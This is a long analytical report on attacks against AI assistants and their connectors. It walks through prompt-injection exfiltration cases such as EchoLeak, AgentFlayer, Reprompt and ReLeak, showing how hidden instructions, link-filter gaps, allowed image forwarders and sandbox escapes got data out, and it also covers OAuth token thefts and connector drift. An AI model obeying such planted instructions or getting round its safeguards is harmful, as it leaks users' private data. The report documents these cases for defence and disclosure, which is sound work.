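Each plugin had to declare its operations and their arguments, and ChatGPT could call only those operations. OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it, and users chose which ones to enable for each conversation. Plugin code ran on the developer's servers, not on the user's computer. Li and colleagues note that MCP lacks some of these restrictions, because its servers can run locally and anyone can distribute one without a mandatory review. They describe plugins as the only widely used design that limited an extension to a declared, reviewable set of actions.

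How much it helped to declare a plugin's operations depended on OpenAI's review. Chat with Code could make private repositories public, so its declared operations must have included that ability, yet OpenAI approved it. The declaration also covered only the interface. The developer controlled the server and could change what an operation did after approval, so Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host the plugins' code themselves.

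Li and colleagues also credit plugins with keeping instructions separate from data, which is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's demonstration. Like MCP, plugins separated the two in the calls the model sent but not in the text it received, and the call to Zapier in that demonstration was permitted.

A hidden instruction could also leak data from ChatGPT without a plugin, through the URL of an image. According to Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, OpenAI began to address this in December 2023 by checking whether each image was "safe" before displaying it, but it did not block all outside images.

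## How have emails, shared files and messages been used to draw data out?

Loaded images could still carry data out of assistants after OpenAI retired plugins. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to organisations. An outsider had to email an employee, and the employee had to ask Copilot a question afterwards, which could be an ordinary one about work. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. The public register of security flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

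### From an email to an outside server

Copilot had several defences against this kind of attack. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim got past each one.

The email first had to pass a classifier, a model Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them from reaching Copilot's language model. Aim's email passed because it read like a normal message to a colleague, with instructions addressed to the recipient and no mention of an assistant. Ravia considers such classifiers hard to train because good examples of real injections are scarce and an attacker can endlessly vary the topic, tone and language. A stricter classifier would probably also block legitimate emails that contain requests.

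Copilot then had to find the email. It answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the user's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. Many such systems search by meaning, so an email about one subject comes up only for questions close to that subject. Aim's researchers wrote a long email with sections on several staff matters, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in each. They expected the search system to split the email into passages and index them separately, giving the email more chances to match a question. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

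The email was now in the same context as the user's private material. Its instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive item there and put it in a web address, so the attacker didn't need to know what the company had. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was the confused deputy because it was allowed to read both the email and the files.

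Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so an attacker needed another way to get the data out. If Copilot's answer contained a link to the attacker's site with the secret in its address, a click would send the secret there. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but Markdown, the notation the model uses to format text, allows several ways of writing a link. Copilot's filter caught the usual form, where the address directly follows the link text, but missed a form that gives the address separately.

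The same gap let an image through, and a browser fetches an image without waiting for a click. But Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the image. Many Microsoft services were on it, and a few of them would fetch any address on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found one in Teams that required nothing from the user. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the secret in the address. A content security policy controls only where the browser connects, so it couldn't stop a Microsoft server from passing the request on.

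Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have drawn attention to the attacker's email. But the email asked the recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it named. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the user would have noticed at most a broken image.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a full fix in May, before the details became public on June 11. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. As far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before then. Microsoft told Aim that the attack had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. They also mention reported options to restrict Copilot's use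 of external communications. Microsoft now offers a data-loss-prevention rule for external email.

Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a working AI product. Rehberger had extracted an email through ChatGPT plugins two years earlier, and both attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. However, Rehberger's attack worked only if the user asked ChatGPT to open the attacker's page, whereas in EchoLeak, Copilot found Aim's email by itself.

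### A document the user uploads

In August 2025 the AI security company Zenity published *AgentFlayer*, an attack on ChatGPT's connectors. The attacker hides instructions in a document, in tiny white text that a reader wouldn't notice. When the user uploads the document and asks for a summary, ChatGPT instead searches the user's connected Google Drive for API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a service. It then puts the keys in the address of an image, and loading the image sends them to the attacker.

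This attack is harder to aim than an email because the user has to bring the document into the chat. Zenity suggests that a malicious employee could improve the odds by adding hidden text to many of the company's documents. After the upload, the user doesn't have to click on anything else. The researchers used Google Drive as their example, but they expected the same method to work with GitHub, SharePoint or any other connected service.

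The researchers' first attempt failed because ChatGPT checked each image's address before displaying it, the defence that OpenAI had begun to introduce in December 2023, and rejected their test server. They then put an image on Azure Blob Storage, a well-known Microsoft cloud service that ChatGPT accepted as safe. Anyone can rent space there, so an attacker could open an account and log every request for a file, including any text added to the address.

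Zenity's Michael Bargury told Wired that he had reported the flaw earlier in the year and that OpenAI had quickly blocked the technique. Radware's ZombieAgent attack and OpenAI's later Lockdown Mode show that ChatGPT's outbound channels still needed more work after that.

### A post in a chat channel

A year before AgentFlayer, PromptArmor had found a related flaw in Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat service. In its August 2024 demonstration, a user kept an API key in a private conversation. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, posted instructions in a public channel that the user had never joined. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the assistant retrieved both the key and the attacker's instructions. Its answer contained what looked like a link for logging in again, with the key in the link's address. If the user clicked the link, the attacker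 received the key.

Unlike an attack by email, this one normally required someone inside the workspace, although a member could also bring in the instructions by uploading an outsider's file. The attacker never gained permission to read the private conversation. Slack at first replied that every member can search public channels by design, which was true but did not address the complaint that a public message could change what the assistant did with a private one. After PromptArmor went public, Slack said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

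### Tickets and wiki pages

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, where teams track tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, where they keep wiki pages. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide to organising tickets and asks Rovo to organise their own. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as part of the job, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's site, and opens that address.

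PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connector, instead of in an uploaded file. A customer could file such a ticket without having to persuade an employee to upload anything. Rovo can also read other services through its connectors, so an attacker could extract data from those services in the same way.

Rovo had a tool for opening web addresses, so it didn't need an image or a browser to get the data out, unlike Copilot in EchoLeak. It could open an address it had written itself, without asking the user for approval. The attack still worked after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting didn't remove the tool that opens search results. An administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo was offline. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from its answers, which gives attackers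 another way to send data out.

PromptArmor reported these flaws on May 23, 2026. Atlassian thanked it and opened a case, but sent nothing further in more than two months, despite several reminders. The flaws were still open when PromptArmor published in August.

That same month, *RovoBlast* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, described a separate attack on Rovo that Atlassian had already fixed. An attacker could send a user a link to Atlassian's own website with a prompt in the URL. One click opened Rovo in the user's account and ran the prompt. Rovo could then collect internal data and send it out through ResearchAgent, its tool for browsing the web in several steps. The attacker didn't need to know the organisation's ID, because Atlassian filled in the user's default organisation if the link left it out.

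Varonis advises customers to disconnect services they don't use and to keep legal, financial and personnel material away from Rovo. Removing Rovo is harder because, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, blocking it in one Jira app leaves its search and chat available as long as any other Jira app on the same site has it enabled.

### Copilot after EchoLeak

After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, researchers found more ways to take data out of its assistants. Some attacks affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, as EchoLeak had, and others affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product.

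Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that also starts with a click on a link containing a prompt. The link leads to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot runs the prompt as if the user had typed it. Unlike an injection hidden in an email, the prompt appears to come from the user, so training a model to trust the user more than a document doesn't help.

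Copilot had a safeguard to keep personal information out of the web addresses it opened, but it applied only to the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first address but sent it in the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, such as asking for the user's location and later for a summary of their last conversation. These later requests weren't visible in the original link. Closing the Copilot tab didn't stop the attack, which needed no connectors. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported it on August 31, 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026.

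Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) used the consumer version of Copilot to reach data in the user's connected accounts, including Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar. A prompt in a link normally filled in Copilot's text box and waited for the user to press Enter, but Varonis found an undocumented setting that ran the prompt immediately. Varonis learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack couldn't work. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. The attacker's prompt could have Copilot encode such data, add it to a web address and open that address, as it would open a page to summarise it.

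CoSnitch could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page, hidden text on the page could make it save the attacker's instructions. These would affect every later conversation until the user found and deleted them, even if they changed their account password. Varonis reported its findings in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped fixes on August 18, 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301.

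According to the Reprompt report, the flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) showed, to the researchers' surprise, that the same kind of link worked in that product's search feature, where it could reach an organisation's mail, meetings and files.

As a safeguard, Copilot had the browser treat any web code in its answers as plain text, but only after each answer was complete. By then, the browser had already loaded an image that the attacker's prompt had put in the answer. The image address pointed to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's image search then fetched a second address on the attacker's server. In the demonstration, the attack took the title of an email, which can be enough to expose a login code. Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as the browser displays it.

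Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and says the victim has to do something, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) lists 7.5 and says the victim doesn't have to do anything. The attack takes one click, so Lutra's entry fits it better.

**ReLeak** (Microsoft 365). On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak announced three more zero-click attacks in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. All three attacks begin like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary question. They differ in how the data gets out:

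- **Images.** The browser loads an image from Copilot's answer, and Bing's servers pass the data to the attacker.
- **Generated files.** Copilot writes a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers process the new file in the background and contact the link's address.
- **Code.** Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox. The researchers broke through its network restrictions and sent the data straight to their own server.

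The attack through generated files could leak data after the conversation ended. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in tests the data left one to eight minutes later, even if nobody opened the file. Antipov also notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees no network traffic into or out of such sandboxes. Microsoft initially scored the sandbox flaw 7.4, and the score was later revised to 8.6. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affects them.

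The table shows when Microsoft received each report and when it fixed the flaw. The dates of the individual ReLeak fixes come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

| Attack | Product | Entry point | Clicks | Outbound channel | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 | Email | 0 | Image, through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
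| Reprompt | **Consumer** | Link | 1 | Web address that Copilot opens | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 |
| CoSnitch | **Consumer** | Link | 1 | Web address that Copilot opens | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 | Link | 1 | Image, through Bing | Not published | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Microsoft 365 | Email | 0 | Connection from the sandbox | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 |
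| ReLeak, files | Microsoft 365 | Email | 0 | Link in a generated file | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 | Email | 0 | Image, through Bing | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |

These aren't the only such flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from May 7, covers another one, CVE-2026-26129.

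### Do patches end the problem?

Microsoft could fix all of these flaws on its own servers, which protected every customer at once, and none of the finders reports that an earlier attack started working again unchanged. Preventing new attacks that use a similar route has been harder.

Bing is the clearest example of an approved site that forwards requests. It was on the list Ravia published of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, along with the Teams service that EchoLeak used. A year later, SearchLeak sent data out through Bing. Microsoft fixed that in early June 2026, but by August 20 Cato had reported another attack that used Bing, this time without a click. Fixing one Microsoft service that forwards requests doesn't fix the others on the list. Varonis advises security teams to review every approved site that will fetch a user-supplied address, which would cover all of them.

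CoSnitch is weaker evidence that patches fail. It resembles Reprompt and came out seven months later, but Varonis had reported it in December 2025, before Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January. It therefore isn't evidence that researchers got around that fix, only that Microsoft left a closely related flaw open for another seven months.

New features also create new ways for data to leave. Two of the ReLeak attacks used Copilot's ability to create files and run code, and blocking images in answers would not have stopped either. Varonis draws a similar lesson from SearchLeak, where Copilot itself had no internet access but the browser and Bing carried the data out.

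A fairly simple fix for the entry point of attacks that start with a link is for the assistant to show the link's prompt and wait for the user to press Enter. A careless user might still press it, but a single click would no longer be enough to run the attack. Email has no equivalent fix, because people want Copilot to read their mail and it can't reliably distinguish an outsider's instructions from legitimate ones. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Faisal quotes Cato's assessment that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

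Reddy and Gujral argue that a strict separation between outside content and internal data could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, among other things, marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. On its own, this works only if the model follows that instruction. Keeping outside email out of the context would be a stronger protection, but then Copilot couldn't use a customer's message to answer a question about that customer.

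Users are also exposed while they wait for a fix. For more than fourteen months, from August 31, 2025 to November 15, 2026, there was always at least one of these attacks that had been reported to Microsoft but not fully fixed in one of the two products. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, about eight to fix CoSnitch, and between one and four for each of the three ReLeak fixes.

Finding these flaws is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Microsoft can use the same method to find flaws before release, but attackers can use it too, and they need only one working attack.

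### Have criminals used these attacks?

None of these attacks has a known victim. Microsoft told Aim that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and STAR Labs lists SearchLeak as "Not Exploited". Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch, and its account of Reprompt describes only the researchers' own tests. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak. Zenity describes AgentFlayer only as a demonstration. For Rovo, neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reports any use against a real organisation, though The Hacker News cautions that this doesn't prove there was none.

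The companies that found these flaws all sell security products, and a real victim would help them make sales, so they have little reason to play down an attack. But they can see only part of what happens. Microsoft is better placed to check, because data taken through Teams or Bing passes through its servers.

Customers would have had trouble spotting these attacks on their own. PromptArmor found that a user who reopened the Rovo chat saw ordinary suggestions for their tickets and no trace of the leak. In CoSnitch, the request that carried the data out looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page.

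## What happens when a connector's maker or server is breached?

Criminals have taken data through connectors by stealing the credentials behind them. None of the companies involved has described a prompt injection. When a user links an account, the service checks their password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone, and then issues an access token. It doesn't repeat those checks when someone uses the token. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that a thief who holds the token therefore skips both. The token works until it expires or somebody revokes it. Many connectors also hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without involving the user.

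The maker of a third-party connector may store tokens for thousands of customers. A thief who steals those tokens can query each customer's files or mailbox directly, and the risk of theft grows with each additional company that holds a customer's token. Because the thief bypasses the assistant, no approval prompt appears, and removing the assistant's outbound channels doesn't help. Even a read-only file store with no possible injection routes is exposed to this kind of theft.

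The service receives requests that carry a genuine token and stay within its scopes. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack says such attacks often go undetected because the attacker uses only the access the user already has (Krebs on Security, 2025).

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, claims more than 5,000 customers across its products. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

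The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that The Record reported. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. Later they entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop noted that when Salesloft published these findings in September, it had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were stored in the AWS environment.

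*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that attackers used the tokens to steal data from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025. The attackers first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system, then exported records in bulk. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases.

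The attackers then searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Google's researchers think the main aim was to collect credentials. Support cases are a likely place to find them, because people asking for technical help often paste in a key, a password or a log file that contains one. An AWS key left in a support case could let the attackers into a customer's AWS account, which the stolen Salesforce token did not directly give them access to.

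On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

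That turned out to be wrong. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on August 9 to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers also stole tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and Amazon S3, the AWS file storage service. Salesforce blocked Drift from its platform and from Slack on August 28. It restored its connection with Salesloft on September 7, according to SecurityWeek.

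Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later Hacker News report. The larger figure includes organisations that may not have lost data.

Revoking the tokens stopped the attackers from reading more data through Drift, but they could still use any passwords and keys they had already copied. Customers therefore had to search their own Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

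### Context.ai and Vercel

The breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, started with a tool that one employee had connected to a work account. The tool came from Context.ai, a small AI company. In about February 2026, according to the security company Trend Micro, a machine at Context.ai was infected with Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions. The attackers then used Google Workspace OAuth tokens belonging to Context.ai's app.

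Vercel (2026) disclosed the breach on April 19 and described the later steps in its security bulletin:

1. The attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel.
2. That account gave access to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the attacker moved into one of Vercel's internal environments.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs.

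Vercel doesn't say in the bulletin which permissions the employee had given Context.ai. They were probably broad, since a token that could only read a calendar is unlikely to have let anyone take over the account.

The attacker read variables that customers had not marked "sensitive". Vercel stores sensitive variables so that nobody can read them back, but the others can be decrypted to plain text. Variables without the mark can still hold secrets, so Vercel told customers to replace any API keys, database credentials and signing keys stored in them. It also warned that deleting a project wouldn't make those credentials safe.

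Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It also found some compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to the breach. Many developers install Vercel's software packages, so tampering with them could have spread the damage much further. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security company Socket, and found no tampering. It closed the incident on October 16.

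A breach at Context.ai forced some of Vercel's customers to replace their credentials, though they had no reason to know that Context.ai existed. Context.ai's app had hundreds of users across many organisations, and Vercel published the app's identifier so that other Google Workspace administrators could check whether anyone in their organisation had connected it.

### Mittwald

An attacker broke into a connector that Mittwald, a German web host, ran itself. The connector, an MCP server, let customers manage their websites and hosting from an AI assistant. Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline on November 7, 2026, which David summarises in English.

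The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on October 21. From October 23 he behaved like an ordinary customer while registering test accounts and trying simple injection attacks. (In web security this usually means slipping commands into a form or database query, which is different from prompt injection.) On October 27 he opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. On November 4, after the attacker had been in the system for eight days, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, locked his first account and switched the server off.

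The flaw exposed the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A session token keeps a user logged in, so anyone with one of these tokens could use Mittwald's control panel with the customer's full rights, including access to every project that customer could reach. The host's customers are mostly web agencies, which may manage sites for many clients, so a single token could expose many clients' sites. Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. The attacker obtained no passwords, and customers who had never used the MCP server were unaffected.

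Mittwald revoked all tokens, blocked API keys and temporarily disabled logins to the control panel and SSH, a method of remote access to a server. It also told customers to delete unfamiliar SSH users and replace the database and email credentials stored in each project (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*). Otherwise, an attacker who had added an SSH user during those eight days could have returned without the stolen token.

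Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data. It told affected customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes, so the full extent of the loss isn't public. By November 13 it hadn't disclosed what the flaw was either. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the flaw could be in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If it was in a library, other companies' servers might have the same flaw.

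Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps in the logs are only seconds apart and a person would have needed much longer. An ordinary script could explain that speed equally well. On the night before November 12, attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website in another attack. Mittwald found no sign that they reached internal systems this time, but the MCP server remained offline.

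### Open client registration

If the login process will issue an attacker a new token, the attacker doesn't have to break into a token store. Before an application can ask a user for access, the service's login system must have the application's name and the address where it should send login codes. Companies such as Google make developers register these in advance. Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that this is impractical for MCP, because users expect any assistant to work with any server.

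Many MCP servers offer dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown application register itself. The application supplies its own name, logo and return address, and the server gives it an ID. It needs no credentials, so an attacker can register an application as "Claude Desktop". Model Context Protocol warns that a user who sees this familiar name on the approval screen may not realise that a malicious program is requesting access.

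On December 1, 2026, Salt Labs, which had found the account-linking flaws in ChatGPT plugins in 2023, reported that open registration could have led to account takeovers at three large online services it didn't name: a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers Could Have Enabled Account Takeovers* describes how an attacker could register an application and send a link to someone already signed in to the service. One click could then give the attacker that person's access through the service's MCP server, possibly including business files, advertising tools and payment functions.

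Registration alone wasn't enough. Each service also had a second weakness, and each weakness has a known remedy.

| Second weakness | What it allowed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Loose check of the return address | The service sent the login code to the attacker's server | Accept only an exact match with the registered address |
| Approval form that accepted requests from other sites | The attacker's page submitted the approval for the user | Reject approvals that didn't come from the service's own page |
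| Approval not tied to one application | The user's earlier approval of an official AI integration also covered the attacker's application | Ask for approval separately for each application |

The third weakness is another case of the confused deputy, and Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains how it can arise. A company often places its MCP server in front of an older login system, which treats the server as a single application no matter which assistant is connecting. If the user has approved the server once, the older system may not prompt them again, even when a new request comes from an attacker's application. Obsidian reported flaws of this kind to several companies in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September.

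Salt also recommends that services restrict registration to known applications, or at least treat those that register themselves as untrusted. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

The MCP project had already deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, but kept it for compatibility. The preferred replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document, which lists the application's name and permitted return addresses. The application's ID is the web address where the login system reads this document. An attacker can still copy a name, but can't publish the document on Anthropic's domain, for example. Parecki acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem for desktop apps. They receive the login code at an address on the user's own computer, where another program could pose as the app.

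Flaws in MCP logins appear to be very common. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested 119 servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) and found at least one flaw in each. Registration flaws affected 96.6% of the servers, but the researchers picked only servers that offered dynamic registration, so that percentage doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. They confirmed that security checks were missing but, for ethical reasons, did not take real users' data.

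They also found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone could have read its more than 5,000 records, which included names, phone numbers and home or business addresses, without stealing a token.

### Flaws in the MCP software kits

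In September 2026, the MCP project disclosed a flaw in its official Python kit that let a malicious server steal login credentials from the application connecting to it. When an application connects to an MCP server, it asks the server which login service to use. The affected versions didn't always check the answer, so the server could name a login service that an attacker controlled.

The application then sent that service its client secret (the application's own long-lived password), the user's login code, and a one-time proof key that normally makes a stolen code useless. With these, the attacker could get a token from the real login service. The security company Cycode found the flaw and completed the whole exchange in a test, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). A user would have had little chance of noticing,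 because the page where they approved the login was genuine. Applications that log in without a person present didn't need that approval.

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw by working out which login service to expect and refusing any other. For two of the login methods that run without a person, the update has no effect until the developer also sets "issuer" to the correct login service. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers whose application may have connected to an untrusted server also need to replace the application's client secret and revoke the application's tokens.

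The project's TypeScript kit had a similar problem the following month. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports five flaws disclosed on October 20. Three of them remain after an update unless developers also change their own code or settings. One flaw made servers accept tokens that a login system had issued for a different service. Zhou and colleagues note that the MCP standard had required servers to check for this since June 2025.

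### How do these harms compare with prompt injection?

These breaches harmed real organisations, whereas the injection attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT, Slack AI and Rovo have no known victims. The breaches also reached far more data at once. An attacker using EchoLeak had to wait for an employee to ask a question and could take only what fitted in an image address. The Drift attackers could request thousands of records at a time from one company after another, without any employee doing anything.

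Some of the difference may come from how easy each attack is to detect. The Drift attackers deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs still recorded the queries. A user whose assistant leaks a document through an image may have no comparable record, so a successful injection could go unreported.

Token theft is easier to stop than prompt injection once someone notices it. Revoking a token ends the access immediately, and developers can fix a faulty login check completely, whereas prompt injection still has no complete fix. But the three companies took between eight days and about two months to act or disclose, and customers could do little in the meantime. Customers can't inspect how a connector's maker stores tokens, but they can limit how many makers hold one. Narrower scopes and shorter lifetimes also reduce what a thief can do with each stolen token.

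## Does an approved connector stay as it was?

A company that limits which developers hold its tokens usually reviews each connector once, before staff start using it. The review covers the connector's tools, descriptions and scopes at that time. The developer can change all of them later, which researchers call drift.

PromptArmor followed the connectors in the Claude and ChatGPT directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed in that time.

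| Change | Count |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed which inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the web address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |
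| Existing tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |

Dropbox changed in several of these ways at once. It went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. The number marked "destructive", meaning able to delete or overwrite something, rose from 0 to 4. The number of scopes in its listing went from 0 to 8, but Dropbox could already write in May, so the earlier listing probably just didn't declare its scopes. Some of the 86 "new" scopes may therefore be permissions that connectors already had.

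Adding a single tool to a connector can open a route for data to leave. For example, if the developer of a read-only connector for a file store that holds files from outsiders adds a tool for sharing those files, that tool creates the connector's first possible route. The administrator who approved the connector may not know about the change.

The directories also grew between early May and the end of June. ChatGPT's went from 1,014 connectors to 1,933 and from 7,148 tools to 20,214. Claude's grew more slowly, from 428 connectors to 535 and from 5,905 tools to 7,750. The share of tools that can write rose from 27.6% to 31.5% in ChatGPT but stayed at about 28% in Claude.

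### How much of this is a security problem?

Most of these changes are probably ordinary product work, such as adding a tool for drawing charts or correcting a confusing description. PromptArmor counted changes but didn't report that any of them was malicious or harmed anyone. It also sells a service that monitors connectors for such changes. The "9 minutes" in its title is an average across both directories, so a company can't learn much from it about the connectors it uses. If a company had 20 connectors that changed at the average rate, about seven of them would have changed in the six weeks.

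The 37% figure may understate the share of connectors that changed among those listed for the whole period. PromptArmor's total is 2,517 connectors, but the two directories together held at most 2,468 at any of the times it reports. Some connectors must therefore have been listed for only part of the period, so they had less time to change.

Independent research has found that servers in the public MCP registry, where anyone can list one, can change after they are published. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

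Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much less change. Only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, and among servers observed often enough to judge, three quarters never changed in 89 days. This is lower than PromptArmor's 37% because registry entries don't contain tool definitions, so a developer can add ten tools or rewrite every tool description without altering the entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which examined the tools, found that 54.6% of the servers' original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version.

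### Why does a rewritten description matter?

A developer can change what an assistant does without changing the connector's code. Because the model chooses tools by their descriptions, a new description can work as a new instruction. PromptArmor gives the example of a description that changes from an instruction not to call the tool with sensitive data to an instruction to call it every time. A tool that took an email address might also start taking a name, postal address and phone number, which the model could supply from elsewhere in the conversation. An administrator who compared only the tool names would miss both changes.

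In 2026 ChatGPT added a field in which a connector can give the model general instructions that aren't tied to any one tool. No connector used the field in early May, but 283 did by the end of June. Most use it to help the model work with the connector. The Aleph connector's instructions tell the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

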